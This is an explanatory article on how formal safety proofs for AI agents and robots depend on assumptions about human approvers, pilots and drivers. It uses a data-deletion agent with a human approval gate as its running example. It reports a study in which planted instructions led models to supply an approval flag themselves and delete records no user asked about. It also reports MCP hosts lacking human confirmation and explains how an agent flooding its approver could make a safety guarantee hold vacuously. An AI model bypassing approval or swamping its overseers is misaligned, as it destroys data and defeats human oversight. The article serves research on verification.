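# Assumptions about human behaviour in safety proofs for AI agents

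## What a safety proof establishes and where people enter it

A safety proof for an AI agent is a mathematical argument that the agent behaves acceptably as long as its surroundings behave in a stated way. The technique comes from formal methods, a branch of computer science used to check chips and programs against exact specifications. Chips mostly interact with other circuits, but an agent's surroundings include the people who instruct it, supervise it and live with the results. Anyone proving something about the agent therefore has to state how those people act.

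Take a software agent that tidies a company's databases and file stores. It may read everything and propose any deletion, but it may delete data only after a person approves. To turn that rule into something provable, write a run of this deletion agent as a sequence of events e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on, which verification researchers call a trace. Two kinds of event matter here: approve(p, d), in which person p approves the deletion of data d, and delete(d). The rule becomes a property of traces:

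G₁: for every i, if eᵢ = delete(d), then eⱼ = approve(p, d) for some j < i and some authorised person p.

Tools for enforcing rules of this kind already exist. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presented Agent-C, which has a small language for stating which events must come before others. In one example, a shop's service agent must identify a customer before it opens an order. The formal rule requires more than that English sentence states: the identity check must come earlier in the trace and have succeeded, the order must exist, and the customer must own it. When the language model drafts a tool call, Agent-C adds the call to the trace so far and uses a logic solver to check whether the result still obeys the rule. If it does not, the model has to draft another call. On retail and airline tasks, this raised the rate of rule-abiding behaviour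 from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. G₁ needs to be written with similar care. If d is the name of a folder, new files can be added to it between the approval and the deletion, and as written, one approval permits any number of later deletions under the same name.

Other checks run before the agent starts. *Agentproof* (2026) describes a tool that examines an agent's workflow graph, which shows which steps can follow which. Among other things, the tool checks whether the workflow includes a step where a person must decide. Of the 18 workflows in its test set, 10 had no such step.

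Nothing so far depends on what the person is like. A gate that stays shut until an approval arrives enforces G₁ with a careful approver, a careless one, or none at all. But the company did not install the gate because it cares about the order of events in a log. It wants to keep data that its staff still need:

G₂: the agent deletes d only if an authorised person wants d gone.

Deriving G₂ from G₁ requires a premise about people. This premise, H, is that a person approves the deletion of d only if they want d gone, and that they do not change their mind before the agent acts. If the agent deletes d, then by G₁ some authorised person approved that deletion earlier. By H, that person wanted d gone and still does, which is G₂. The proof is correct, and nearly all the ways its conclusion could fail in an office are ways H could be false.

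G₂ is a guarantee, meaning a property of the agent that someone has proved under a condition. This condition, called the environment assumption, is a precise statement about everything outside the verified agent, here H together with whatever the gate relies on. Discharging an assumption means establishing by proof or evidence that it holds, so that the guarantee applies.

### From the model to the world

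Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe verification as taking three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to check. People usually belong in the environment model, but they can belong partly to the system when a person and a machine share control. All three inputs are mathematical objects, and the output, either yes or no with a counterexample, applies only to those objects.

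Getting from there to a working deployment takes a further step. Write M for the model, D for the deployed system with its real users, A for the environment assumption and G for the guarantee, and read "⊨" as "satisfies":

M ⊨ (A ⇒ G), by proof
D ⊨ A, by evidence
therefore D ⊨ G.

If the guarantee holds in the model whenever the assumption does, and the assumption is true of the deployment, then the guarantee is true of the deployment. (The assume-guarantee rule chains such conditionals across the parts of a larger system.) The inference also needs every run of D to match some run of M, and it is convenient to count that as part of A. Mathematicians can settle the first premise by mathematics alone, but the second is about disks, networks and staff, and researchers often don't examine it. In the keynote abstract *Assumptions in computer science*, Esteves-Veríssimo complains that once designers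 have shown an algorithm correct under its assumptions, "from a mathematical viewpoint, we are done".

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, split the middle line into pieces that someone can examine. In their design the agent must attach a machine-checkable proof to each tool call, and a gatekeeper program runs the call only if the proof is valid. They show that the recorded state of the system then obeys the agreed constraints at every moment, even when the agent is malicious. Safety in the world is a separate theorem with two extra conditions. Fidelity requires the record to remain a true description of the world. Adequacy requires that any world which a compliant record truly describes is a safe one. If ρ(w, s) means that record s correctly describes world w, C(s) that the record complies, and Safe(w) that the world is as the parties want it, adequacy is the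 implication

ρ(w, s) ∧ C(s) ⇒ Safe(w).

For the deletion agent, s is the log of approvals and deletions, and C(s) is the ordering rule G₁. Fidelity fails if a script with the same credentials deletes files without the deletions being logged, or if the log attributes a browser extension's click to an engineer. Adequacy fails if the engineer clicked without reading the request. Checking G₁ reveals neither failure. Ciliberto and colleagues credit the underlying distinction to Jackson and Zave's work on software requirements and to Smith, who observed in 1985 that a proof connects a system to a model of it but does not establish how the model relates to the world. Their own framework lets a human reviewer settle questions that no formula captures, such as whether a hotel suits a family, and the reviewer's verdict then "counts as the truth". This is a legitimate way to finish a proof, but the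 proof checker cannot find the reviewer's mistakes.

A proof that relies on careful approvers also makes a more basic assumption, that the approval came from a person. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, tested this assumption for software that uses the Model Context Protocol, the common way of connecting agents to outside tools. Either the host application can prompt the user before it forwards a call, or the server that offers the tool can send a prompt back through the host. Reading source code, they found no approval step by default in 32 of 41 popular open-source hosts and development kits, and they estimate that 90% of destructive tools in the official registry have no confirmation on the server side. When they paired destructive tools with 25 host applications, 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced human approval under default settings. Adding seven closed-source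 applications lowered the figure to 47.5%, so the exact share depends on which products are counted. One database server prompts the user before it drops a database, but drops it anyway if the host cannot relay the prompt. Some popular hosts neither relay the prompt nor show one of their own.

Another result from Yao and colleagues affects how a verifier should define approve(p, d). Some deletion tools run only if the call includes the argument "confirm=true", which the language model can supply by itself. The researchers planted instructions for agents to delete a record that the user had not mentioned. The instructions did not name the flag, but the tool's description did. In 127 of 169 attempts, the model set the flag and the deletion went through. A verifier who had treated that flag as the approval event would have a valid proof of G₁, but G₁ would hold even in runs where nobody had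 approved anything.

### How often proofs mention people

Researchers surveyed 104 papers on cyber-physical systems (computer-controlled machines such as cars and robots), published between 2014 and 2024, and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. They gave each assumption one or more subject tags, 637 in all. About half of the tags concern the model itself, either how it simplifies the system (35.5%) or whether that simplification is valid (14.3%). Fixed resources such as simulators and risk maps account for 10.0%, and the environment with its other agents for 7.1%. Human behaviour has its own tag, but it is rare. Together with faults and tampering, it accounts for only about a dozen tags (1.9%).

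This count probably misses papers that model people in detail, because human interaction was outside the survey's scope. The surveyors also warn that the line between "human behaviour" and "environment" is blurry, so a pedestrian may be counted under "environment". Even so, safety was the most common kind of guarantee in the sample, at 27%, and at most about a dozen of the sample's 423 assumptions are labelled "human behaviour". Papers that do not state assumptions about people usually still make them. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling and Integrating Human Interaction Assumptions in Medical Cyber-Physical System Design*, report that designers of such systems often document these assumptions informally or leave them implicit, and warn that in medical equipment the omission can lead to catastrophes.

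### The roles a person can have

The assumptions a proof has to make about a person depend on that person's role in relation to the agent. A principal is a person whose instructions and interests the agent is meant to serve. When a manager tells the deletion agent to clear out old test data, a proof that the agent serves the manager has to assume something about how that instruction relates to what the manager wants, including whether the manager wants to delete the one test database that a colleague still uses.

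An overseer is a principal, or someone acting for one, who watches the agent and can refuse or stop its actions. The approver in G₁ is an overseer, and H is an assumption about when overseers approve actions. The manager and the approver may be the same person, but the two assumptions can fail separately because someone who gives a clear instruction may still approve an action carelessly.

People also enter a safety proof as a source of training data. Suppose the company trains the agent on two years of past approvals so that it learns which deletions to propose. Any guarantee about what it learned depends on an assumption about how those choices reflected what people wanted at the time. If that assumption is wrong, the error is already in the agent before the current approver sees any requests. Seshia and colleagues raise this problem for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's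 goals from their behaviour. They point out that its accuracy depends on the quantity and quality of the data and on which features of the situation the designer included.

A bystander is someone the agent can affect but who has no authority over it. The customers whose records sit in the company's database are bystanders, and the proof needs almost no assumption about their behaviour because they never touch the system. The driver in the lane next to an automated car is also a bystander, but a proof about the car mainly has to bound what that driver does in the next two seconds.

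Much of the best evidence about human behaviour comes from the road, both from bystanders of this kind and from drivers who supervise a partly automated car. The driver models that Seshia and colleagues describe from their own earlier work came from experiments in driving simulators. Applying such findings to the principals of a software agent requires an argument, which will differ from one finding to the next. Physics limits how hard another driver can brake, but there is no comparable limit on what an engineer can approve with one click. Findings about lapses in attention during long uneventful drives seem more likely to transfer, since an approver who sees a hundred harmless requests in a row is also waiting for something that rarely happens. However, a driver who crashes may be hurt and learns of the mistake at once, while an approver may not learn of it until months later.

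### What to ask of each assumption

H is a strong enough assumption for the proof. The weaker assumption that people open a request before they approve it is not, because someone can read a request and misunderstand it. Seshia and colleagues recommend looking for the weakest assumption that still suffices, since a weaker assumption is true of more people more often. The proof still needs some limit on what people do. If the model allows them to do anything, G₁ still holds for the deletion agent but G₂ does not, and verifying a car in rush-hour traffic produces so many unrealistic collisions that the verification is useless.

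Is it true often enough? Hardly any statement about people holds without exception, so the useful form is a rate. Let q be the overseer's miss rate, the share of harmful actions that they let through. If the agent proposes n harmful deletions and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one goes through is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at 1% and n at 100, that is 63%. There is a second uncertainty on top, because q itself comes from a sample of people. The surveyors of cyber-physical systems recommend stating both:

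Pr over samples [ Pr over runs [ G ] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where α is the risk accepted in operation and δ the risk that the study drew an unrepresentative sample. Few authors write this way. Probability, distributions and statistics together made up 14.1% of the formal ingredients that the surveyors found in assumptions.

Seshia and colleagues want assumptions that the system can check efficiently while it runs. A program monitoring the deletion agent can record that an approval arrived, which account it came from, and how many seconds after the request it appeared. But H is about whether the engineer wanted the data gone, which the program cannot observe, so it cannot directly detect when H fails. These records are at best evidence for H, and someone has to show how good that evidence is.

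The agent itself may be able to affect whether an assumption holds. For files and credentials, Ciliberto and colleagues prevent this by isolating the agent so that it can act only through calls that the gatekeeper has checked. The remaining assumptions then no longer depend on which agent is running. An overseer is harder to isolate, because the request has to reach the person who decides. The deletion agent writes that request, chooses when to send it, and determines how many other requests arrive that day. Whether H holds for the engineer can therefore depend on the agent that the proof is about. Proposals for guaranteed safe AI have the same difficulty wherever they rely on a person's judgement.

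## Writing human behaviour into a compositional proof

A model checker is a program that explores every possible run of a model. The number of states it has to explore can grow exponentially with the number of components, so verifiers prefer to check one component at a time and combine the results. The assume-guarantee rule gives the conditions under which this is valid. Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Cobleigh, in *Assume-guarantee Verification of Source Code with Design-Level Assumptions*, state its simplest form and apply it to control software for an experimental Mars rover. Write M for the component under study, E for everything else, M ∥ E for the two running together, and ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ for the claim that any system which contains M and satisfies A also satisfies P. Then:

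⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ (agent premise)
⟨true⟩ E ⟨A⟩ (environment premise)
therefore ⟨true⟩ M ∥ E ⟨P⟩.

If the agent satisfies P whenever A holds, and the rest of the system satisfies A, then the whole system satisfies P. This conclusion holds without any assumption, so A no longer appears in it.

When M and E are both programs, a model checker can determine whether both premises hold. Suppose M works correctly only if the other components open each file before they close it. The tool checks M while ignoring every run that breaks this assumption, then separately checks that the other components never break it. If they do, the tool returns a run that shows how, and either E has a bug or A was stronger than M required. Giannakopoulou and colleagues automated this process. A learning algorithm proposes an assumption, the checker tests both premises, and each counterexample makes the next proposal stronger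 or weaker. The loop always terminates for the finite models they use.

For the deletion agent, E consists of the approval service and the engineer who answers its requests. The service has source code, so a verifier can prove that it records an approval of d only when the engineer presses the button for d. The engineer has no source code to verify. A verifier could write a small state machine that reads each request and answers it correctly, and then prove H of that machine. But the proof would apply only to the machine, leaving open the original question of whether the engineer behaves that way.

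A company can collect evidence about the engineer, for example by mixing 300 requests to delete data that staff still need into the engineer's normal work. If the engineer refuses all 300, the company can be 95% confident that the engineer would approve fewer than about 1% of such requests, provided the planted requests resemble real ones and the engineer treats them the same way. This is useful evidence, but the environment premise cannot express a rate, so the company still has only the conditional guarantee. Giannakopoulou and colleagues recognise the same limit for autonomous systems, where an assumption may look reasonable to the developer but "cannot be discharged because the environment is unknown". They suggest monitoring such assumptions during operation.

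Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, respond to the missing premise by proving a weaker claim. A conventional safety proof tries to establish □¬bad, where □ means "at every future moment". They try to establish □B¬bad, where B means "the agent believes that". They run the agent's decision-making program against every combination of inputs it could receive, which requires no assumption about the people or objects behind those inputs. They add assumptions about the world afterwards, as separate statements that a user can read.

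One of their scenarios is urban search and rescue, where a proof would need assumptions about how people behave. Suppose a robot searches a building room by room. Checking its program can show that it enters every room and reports everyone it detects. To conclude that it reports everyone in the building, a verifier also has to assume that the sensors work and that nobody walks from an unsearched room into one the robot has already searched. The second assumption holds if survivors stay where they are, but changing the program can't ensure that they will.

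### Computing the weakest assumption

H came from thinking about how an approval could go wrong, but a program can also derive it from a model of the agent. The model below follows one piece of data, d, and one engineer, whose wishes about d may change. For now the model has no time limit, so the engineer can leave a request open indefinitely.

| State | Possible next steps |
|---|---|
| Keep, pending: the engineer wants to keep d, and a deletion request is open | Engineer approves → Keep, approved; refuses → Closed; changes their mind → Gone, pending |
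| Gone, pending: the engineer wants d gone, and a deletion request is open | Engineer approves → Gone, approved; refuses → Closed; changes their mind → Keep, pending |
| Gone, approved | Engineer changes their mind → Keep, approved; agent deletes d → Done |
| Keep, approved | Engineer changes their mind → Gone, approved; agent deletes d → Error |

The computation works backwards from the error:

1. Mark the error state.
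2. Mark every state in which the agent's own next step can lead to a marked state. The agent may delete d at any moment after approval, so this marks "Keep, approved".
3. Remove every environment move that leads into a marked state. Two moves go: approving in "Keep, pending", and changing one's mind in "Gone, approved".
4. If a state in which the environment has to act now has no moves left, mark that state too. Repeat from step 2 until nothing changes.

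Here the procedure stops after one round, because the engineer can still refuse, wait or change their mind while a request is pending. If the procedure ever marks the starting state, no assumption about the environment is enough, and the designer has to change the agent.

The moves that remain make up the weakest assumption, which is H. Under H, the engineer never approves a deletion while wanting to keep the data, and does not start wanting it back between approval and deletion. No weaker assumption would work in this model, because every move the procedure removed can lead straight to an error. H still requires little of the engineer, who could satisfy it by refusing every request or by never opening any.

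The weakest assumption depends on the agent's design, so a designer can weaken it further. If pressing the button deletes the data at once, the state "Gone, approved" no longer exists, and neither does the condition about changing one's mind. A designer could also put deleted data in a recycle bin for thirty days and count only the final purge of wanted data as an error. A mistaken approval then no longer has to lead to an error, because the engineer can restore d at any time before the purge. The procedure therefore allows mistaken approvals and removes only the move of letting the thirtieth day pass while wanting the data back. The resulting condition is weaker than H, since anyone who satisfies H up to the purge also satisfies it. It concerns what the engineer notices rather than what the engineer does, which was the subject of H.

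### When the engineer does not answer

The same thing happens when a request has a time limit. If the approval service waits one hour and then acts on a default, letting the hour pass becomes another move the engineer can make in the model.

If silence counts as approval, letting the hour pass in "Keep, pending" leads to "Keep, approved", which is marked. The procedure therefore removes that move, and the weakest assumption now requires an engineer who wants to keep the data to refuse within the hour. G₂ then depends on someone being available to refuse. The database server that Yao and colleagues found also treats silence as approval, since it drops a database when the host application cannot relay its prompt.

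If silence counts as refusal, the request closes when the hour passes without an answer. No new path leads to the error, so the procedure removes nothing and the safety assumption is still H. Verifiers distinguish safety properties (something bad never happens) from liveness properties (something good eventually happens). G₂ is a safety property, and here it doesn't depend on the engineer answering in time. A timely answer is still needed for the liveness property "data that nobody wants is eventually deleted".

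Suppose, as an invented example, that the engineer misses the one-hour window for 5% of requests, at random, and that 10 out of 200 requests concern data they want to keep. If silence counts as approval, the chance that lateness alone destroys some of that data is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If silence counts as refusal, that chance is zero, but on average nine or ten of the 190 welcome deletions have to wait. If the agent resends every expired request, the longer queue also gives the engineer more opportunities to approve the wrong item.

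Treating silence as refusal is safe only where doing nothing is harmless, which may not be the case in an aircraft. *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) verifies a software copilot for short urban flights on which a human pilot has the final say. The copilot compares three position sensors. If GPS disagrees with the other two, as it may between tall buildings, the copilot reports it as unreliable. It switches to another sensor only if the pilot agrees, so if the pilot doesn't respond, the aircraft keeps using GPS.

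The pilot appears in the model as a component with its own contract. For each sensor, at time step t, it reads:

unreliableₜ₋₁ ⇔ (answerₜ = agree ∨ answerₜ = disagree).

Under this contract, the pilot answers exactly one step after every alert and at no other time. From this contract and the copilot's, the researchers proved nine properties of the pilot and copilot as a team. One of them, that the pilot responds to alerts, does little more than repeat the pilot's contract. A more informative property is that if the aircraft is using an unreliable sensor, then the pilot disagreed with the alert, the sensor became unreliable only in that step, or there was no reliable sensor to switch to. This property is false if the pilot misses the one-step deadline while another sensor is reliable.

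Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that one cannot really place requirements on a human pilot. They show that the team has the desired properties if the copilot meets its requirements and the pilot meets theirs. They checked the copilot by translating its rules into the input language of a model checker and running 24 queries for the sensor scenario and 26 for an aborted landing. Some requirements had no exact equivalent in that language, so they checked the closest equivalent. For the pilot, they propose simulator trials, and they leave late or missing answers to future work.

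They mention one way to move part of the pilot's contract into software. The pilot should call for an aborted landing only during the landing phase, and a display can enforce this by greying out the button at other times. A verifier can then prove that part of the contract from the display's code, but no display can make the pilot answer an alert.

The exercise uncovered nine errors. Five were in the copilot's design, two in the translation, one in the copilot's requirements and one in the pilot's. In the last, the modelled pilot chose a landing site one time step after the options were ready, which was too late. Formal analysis is good at finding such mismatches between written contracts, but it cannot establish how long a busy pilot takes to choose a landing site.

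Contracts of this kind can also settle who is to blame. Phan-Minh, Cai and Murray (2019), in *Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles*, call it "ill-posed" to seek guarantees for one vehicle without assuming anything about the others. They propose that each self-driving car carry a pair (A, G), where A describes how others are assumed to behave and G describes how the car must behave as long as they do. After a crash, investigators could look for whoever broke the contract. This seems fair between manufacturers who have both agreed to the contract, but the engineer who approves deletions may never have seen H. A log showing that the engineer violated H explains why the guarantee did not apply, but it is a poor basis for blaming the engineer, particularly if nobody could have met the assumption.

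### Assumptions nobody can satisfy

Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2018), in *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions*, work out which statements may serve as assumptions at all. Their setting is synthesis, in which a program constructs the agent's behaviour from a specification instead of checking behaviour that someone else designed. They define a strategy as a rule that fixes a party's next move for every possible history. A statement ω qualifies as an environment assumption only if the environment has at least one strategy that makes ω true whatever the agent does. An agent strategy σ then achieves a goal γ under ω if

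for every environment strategy τ that ensures ω, the run of σ against τ satisfies γ.

If no such τ exists, the condition holds for every σ and γ, because there are no cases to check. Every agent then achieves every goal, including contradictory ones.

An assumption like this is easy to write by accident. Suppose a verifier assumes that the engineer answers every request within the hour and also, to be realistic, that the engineer answers at most 20 requests an hour. Nothing in the model stops the agent from sending 21 requests in an hour, so no engineer can guarantee both. By the definition above, even an agent that deletes everything then counts as safe. The remedy is to limit the agent to 20 requests an hour. The verifier can prove that limit because it is a property of software, and the limit makes the assumption about the engineer satisfiable again.

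Synthesis adds the danger that an agent will make the assumption A false instead of achieving the goal G. A natural way to set up the problem is to search for an agent that makes the implication A ⇒ G true, and either outcome does so. Suppose A states that the engineer answers requests in time, and the system treats silence as approval. An agent that floods the engineer with requests can make A false, and then it satisfies the implication whatever it deletes. The definition of Aminof and colleagues excludes this, since an agent cannot falsify an assumption that the environment can uphold against every agent. They also proved that, for a legitimate assumption, an agent strategy for the implication exists exactly when one exists for the goal under the assumption. Engineers can therefore keep using existing synthesis methods if they first check that the assumption is legitimate. For assumptions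 written in linear temporal logic, the standard language for properties of runs, that check takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

Researchers have not agreed on a complete way to treat assumptions. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) set four goals for handling assumptions and argued that each approach they reviewed falls short of at least one.

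The logical test examines the modelled engineer, so it can miss assumptions that no real person could meet. If the model contains nothing about reading speed, "the engineer answers every request correctly within one second" passes the test, because a state machine can do this for any number of requests. The resulting proof is valid and not empty in the logical sense, but it doesn't apply to any company with human staff. To catch this, the verifier has to put human limits into the model, such as a minimum reading time, and those numbers have to come from measurements.

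### Adversary, Markov chain or player

Besides restricting what a person may do, a verifier has to assume something about how the person chooses among the remaining moves. *Stochastic Games for Interactive Manipulation Domains* (Muvvala, Wells and colleagues, 2024) compares three models for a robot arm that builds things from blocks while a human moves the same blocks.

Reactive synthesis treats the person as an adversary. The robot needs a strategy that completes its task against every sequence of human moves, and if one exists, the guarantee has no exceptions within the model. Often none exists. For example, a human who keeps taking blocks away can stop the robot from building any tower. Earlier work avoided this problem by capping the total number of human interventions at k. Muvvala and colleagues find the cap unrealistic. With k = 30, the robot acts after the thirtieth intervention as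 though there will never be another, even though thirty interventions are surely a reason to expect more.

Adversarial models also affect how the robot behaves. *Efficient Symbolic Approaches for Quantitative Reactive Synthesis with Finite Tasks* (2023) calls the resulting strategies "unfriendly", because a robot that expects the human to drive up its costs will avoid interacting at all. The paper's alternative gives the robot a reason to try cooperating by choosing the strategy with the least regret, while still guaranteeing that the robot completes the task within a budget. Regret is the gap between the robot's actual cost and the cost it could have achieved had it known how the human would act.

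A proof can model the person as a Markov chain instead of an adversary. In each state, the person makes each move with a fixed probability, so the verifier can calculate how likely the robot is to finish. This describes slips and habits well, but the modelled person has no aims. Muvvala and colleagues think this is unrealistic, since people choose actions to get something they want. Their example is noughts and crosses against a human of unknown skill, who is trying to win but may play badly.

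A stochastic game has both features. The person chooses moves strategically, while chance determines some of the outcomes, such as a grasp that fails 10% of the time. If φ is the task, the robot looks for the strategy that achieves

max over robot strategies, min over human strategies, of Pr[φ].

The resulting probability holds whatever the person chooses to do. Muvvala and colleagues use the richer model to replace the fixed cap with a ratio, such as one human action for every two robot actions, or with a probability that the human stops intervening. They still assume that a person who picks up a block eventually returns it.

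For the deletion agent, the choice of human model determines which guarantees hold. Against an adversarial engineer, only G₁ holds. A Markov engineer who approves the deletion of wanted data 1% of the time gives a probability for G₂, but only if that rate stays the same when requests pile up or a deadline approaches. In a game, H still constrains what the engineer intends, but the verifier can let them choose freely when to answer, in what order, and which welcome deletions to refuse, with a 1% chance of pressing the wrong button whenever they mean to refuse. If the agent makes 20 requests to delete wanted data, G₂ then holds with probability at least 0.99²⁰, about 82%, whatever the engineer chooses.

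This makes the game the most useful of the three for an overseer, but also the hardest to compute. Muvvala and colleagues made building such models about a hundred times more scalable, and still describe their work as only a beginning. They suggest inferring the likelihoods from past data on various people, which leaves open how well an average describes the person beside the robot.

### Turning the assumption into advice

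All of these methods try to describe in advance what a person will do. Another approach is to tell the person what the proof requires. *Synthesizing least-limiting guidelines for safety of semi-autonomous systems* (Tumova and Dimarogonas, 2015) starts from games in which the robot has no winning strategy and computes the fewest restrictions on the human that would give the robot one.

In the assembly example, a human and a robot both attach parts to a piece of type B, and safety means that they never work on the same piece at once. The controller can keep the robot from reaching for a piece the human holds. It has no control over the human, so the guideline is that the human should not reach for a piece the robot holds. A full script that restricted the human to loose B pieces and the robot to pieces the human has already joined would also be safe, but it would give the human far less freedom.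 Similarly, never crossing a street would keep a pedestrian safe, but advice not to cross when a car is close is enough.

Formally, an adviser is a function α that lists the forbidden human moves in each state. Tumova and Dimarogonas accept only advisers under which the game can continue indefinitely, since forbidding every move would leave the person without an allowed one. They score an adviser by the average number of forbidden moves per human turn over a long run, assuming the robot's best strategy and the human's worst. This score can differ from the total number of forbidden moves. In their illustration, an adviser that forbids five moves across three states and one that forbids a single move both score 1, because the robot can avoid the states where the extra prohibitions apply. An adviser that forbids two moves scores worse, because both apply in a state that the robot keeps returning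 to.

This procedure determines both the robot's behaviour and the restrictions, whereas the earlier calculation for the deletion agent took the agent as given. The specification therefore has to include the task as well as safety. Otherwise the procedure could produce an agent that never proposes a deletion, which satisfies G₂ with no assumption about anyone.

*Follow my Advice* (Schuppe, Torre and colleagues, 2023) models a human and a robot as a stochastic game, solves the game with the PRISM-games tool, and computes the weakest assumptions about the human that are sufficient for the robot to complete its task. The robot communicates these assumptions to the human as advice during operation. In an online user study, participants rated this robot as safer, more intelligent and more compliant than one that gave more frequent advice based on stronger assumptions. It also led to fewer violations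 of the specification than a robot that did not communicate.

People rated the robot more favourably under weak assumptions than under strong ones. Violations bear more directly on the proof, and people committed fewer of them when they received advice than when they received none. This supports telling people what the guarantee depends on, but fewer violations are not enough for a guarantee, which requires people to follow the advice every time it matters. The online task also left out the noise, fatigue and physical risk of a shared workshop. Schuppe (2023), in the thesis *Assumptions in Synthesis*, therefore describes the guarantee as conditional on the human following the advice.

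Even so, advice makes the environment premise easier to investigate. A company can measure compliance directly by checking recordings to see whether a person reached for a part after the robot advised against it. By contrast, it is hard to establish afterwards whether an engineer wanted some data gone.

In *Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance*, Gitelson, Nayak and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier methods, including Schuppe and colleagues', for committing the robot to a strategy computed in advance. Their robot adapts to the person first and asks for help only if adapting is not enough. In one demonstration, a robot arm and a human take turns to place or remove blocks on a three-by-three grid. The robot has to keep returning to arrangements in which at least four cells are full and no two full cells are adjacent. The human wants to fill a diagonal, but the robot doesn't know this. A robot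 committed to one arrangement could get stuck in an endless cycle with this human. The adaptive robot recognises the diagonal and builds an arrangement that includes it. If the human keeps making moves that rule out every suitable arrangement, the robot suggests a specific block to remove.

The method stores a compact description of many winning strategies instead of one, so the robot can switch between them as the human's behaviour becomes clear. The researchers also tested it in Overcooked-AI, a cooking game used as a benchmark for cooperation. A probabilistic program played the human, so the results show that the method can handle an unpredictable partner but provide little evidence about whether people comply.

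The guarantee holds if the human eventually listens to the feedback. This assumption is very weak because it sets no deadline and no limit on how often the person may ignore the robot first. It suits a robot whose task is to keep making progress, because a delay only slows the robot down. However, no finite record can disprove the assumption, because a person who has ignored fifty suggestions may still act on the fifty-first.

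## Limits on how people move: drivers, pedestrians and robot co-workers

A driver who ignores all advice still cannot stop a car instantly. People who write safety proofs therefore often assume only that bystanders, including other motorists, move within stated bounds, such as a top speed, a maximum braking rate or the limits set by traffic law. The model then does not have to describe what the person wants or how they decide.

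The best-known proof of this kind concerns the gap between two cars. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) introduces the model behind it, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The three researchers developed RSS at Mobileye, a supplier of driving systems, because they thought test drives could never provide enough evidence of safety. Human drivers in the United States have a fatal accident about once in a million hours. If society expects self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer, a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show that they are, and start again after any change to the planning software.

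### A safe following distance

Suppose a self-driving car follows a human driver along a single lane. The rear car travels at speed vᵣ and the front car at v_f. Four numbers describe what the cars may do: ρ is the rear car's response time, a is its greatest acceleration during that time, b is the braking rate it is sure to reach afterwards, and B is the hardest the front car will ever brake. Only B is an assumption about the human driver. The worst case goes as follows:

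1. The front car brakes at B and stops after v_f²/(2B).
2. The rear car accelerates throughout its response time. It covers vᵣρ + ½aρ² and reaches the speed vᵣ + aρ.
3. The rear car brakes at b and stops after a further (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b).

The rear car must stop behind the front car, so the smallest safe gap is

d = max(0, vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)).

This compares only where the cars stop, but they could in principle collide earlier. To rule that out, the proof needs b to be smaller than B. Then, if the two cars ever have the same speed, the front car is slower from that point on and the gap shrinks until both have stopped, so the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, works through the four possible patterns of speeds and points out that the argument fails unless b is smaller than B.

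The formula covers a single emergency. To extend it to a whole journey, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a situation dangerous when the gap is smaller than d, and they define a "proper response" for the rear car. During the response time, the car may do anything except accelerate faster than a. It must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. If it has stopped, it must stay stopped while the situation is dangerous.

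The proof is by induction over time. It starts at a moment when the gap is safe. The gap must become unsafe before any collision, and when it first does, it is still large enough for the proper response to prevent one. The rear car responds, and either the gap becomes safe again or the car stops without a collision. Both outcomes leave the car in a safe situation, so the same argument applies to the next emergency.

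When several cars are nearby, the self-driving car can work out its response to each one separately and follow the strictest. This works only because the rules never conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached quickly from behind, a car between two others might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) checks this part of RSS with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with continuous motion. It proves that two cars in one lane do not collide, whether they travel in the same direction or towards each other. KeYmaera X also generates runtime monitors, which check during operation whether the observed motion still fits the model. A monitor can detect that the front car has braked harder than B, but only after it happens. Machine checking removes doubt about the algebra but does not help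 justify the choice of B.

### What the braking bound costs

Let both cars travel at 30 m/s, about 108 km/h, with a response time of 1 second, acceleration of up to 3 m/s², own braking of 4 m/s² and an assumed front braking of at most 8 m/s². Then

d = 30 + 1.5 + 136.1 − 56.25 ≈ 111.4 m.

If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead, it stops after 45 m rather than 56.25 m, and the gap is 11.25 m too short. A rear car that did exactly what the worst case allows would hit the stationary car at about 9.5 m/s. It could avoid this by braking at 4.4 m/s² instead of 4, or by not accelerating just before the emergency. The theorem no longer applies once one bound is broken, but this does not necessarily cause a crash, because the proof assumes that everything else also goes as badly as possible.

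A more cautious designer could drop the assumption about the front driver. B is then unlimited, meaning the car ahead could stop instantly, so the last term disappears and the gap grows to 167.6 m. If all cars are 5 m long and keep the minimum gap, a lane carries about 930 cars an hour under the 8 m/s² assumption and about 630 without it.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness. A large B makes the model true of more drivers but makes the car so defensive that it holds up traffic. They want regulators to set the values, since these determine what every driver, human or robotic, may assume about the others. Different values give quite different gaps. Hasuo quotes an example with the same two braking rates, but a response time of 0.3 seconds and acceleration of up to 2 m/s², which reduces the gap at 30 m/s to about 70 m.

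### From "no collision" to "not the cause"

The following distance protects the car in front, but no formula could protect against a lorry that swerves in from the next lane. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues illustrate this with a car on a motorway surrounded by other vehicles. If one of them steers into it, the car in the middle has nowhere to go, and the only way to make sure it is never in that position is to keep it off the road.

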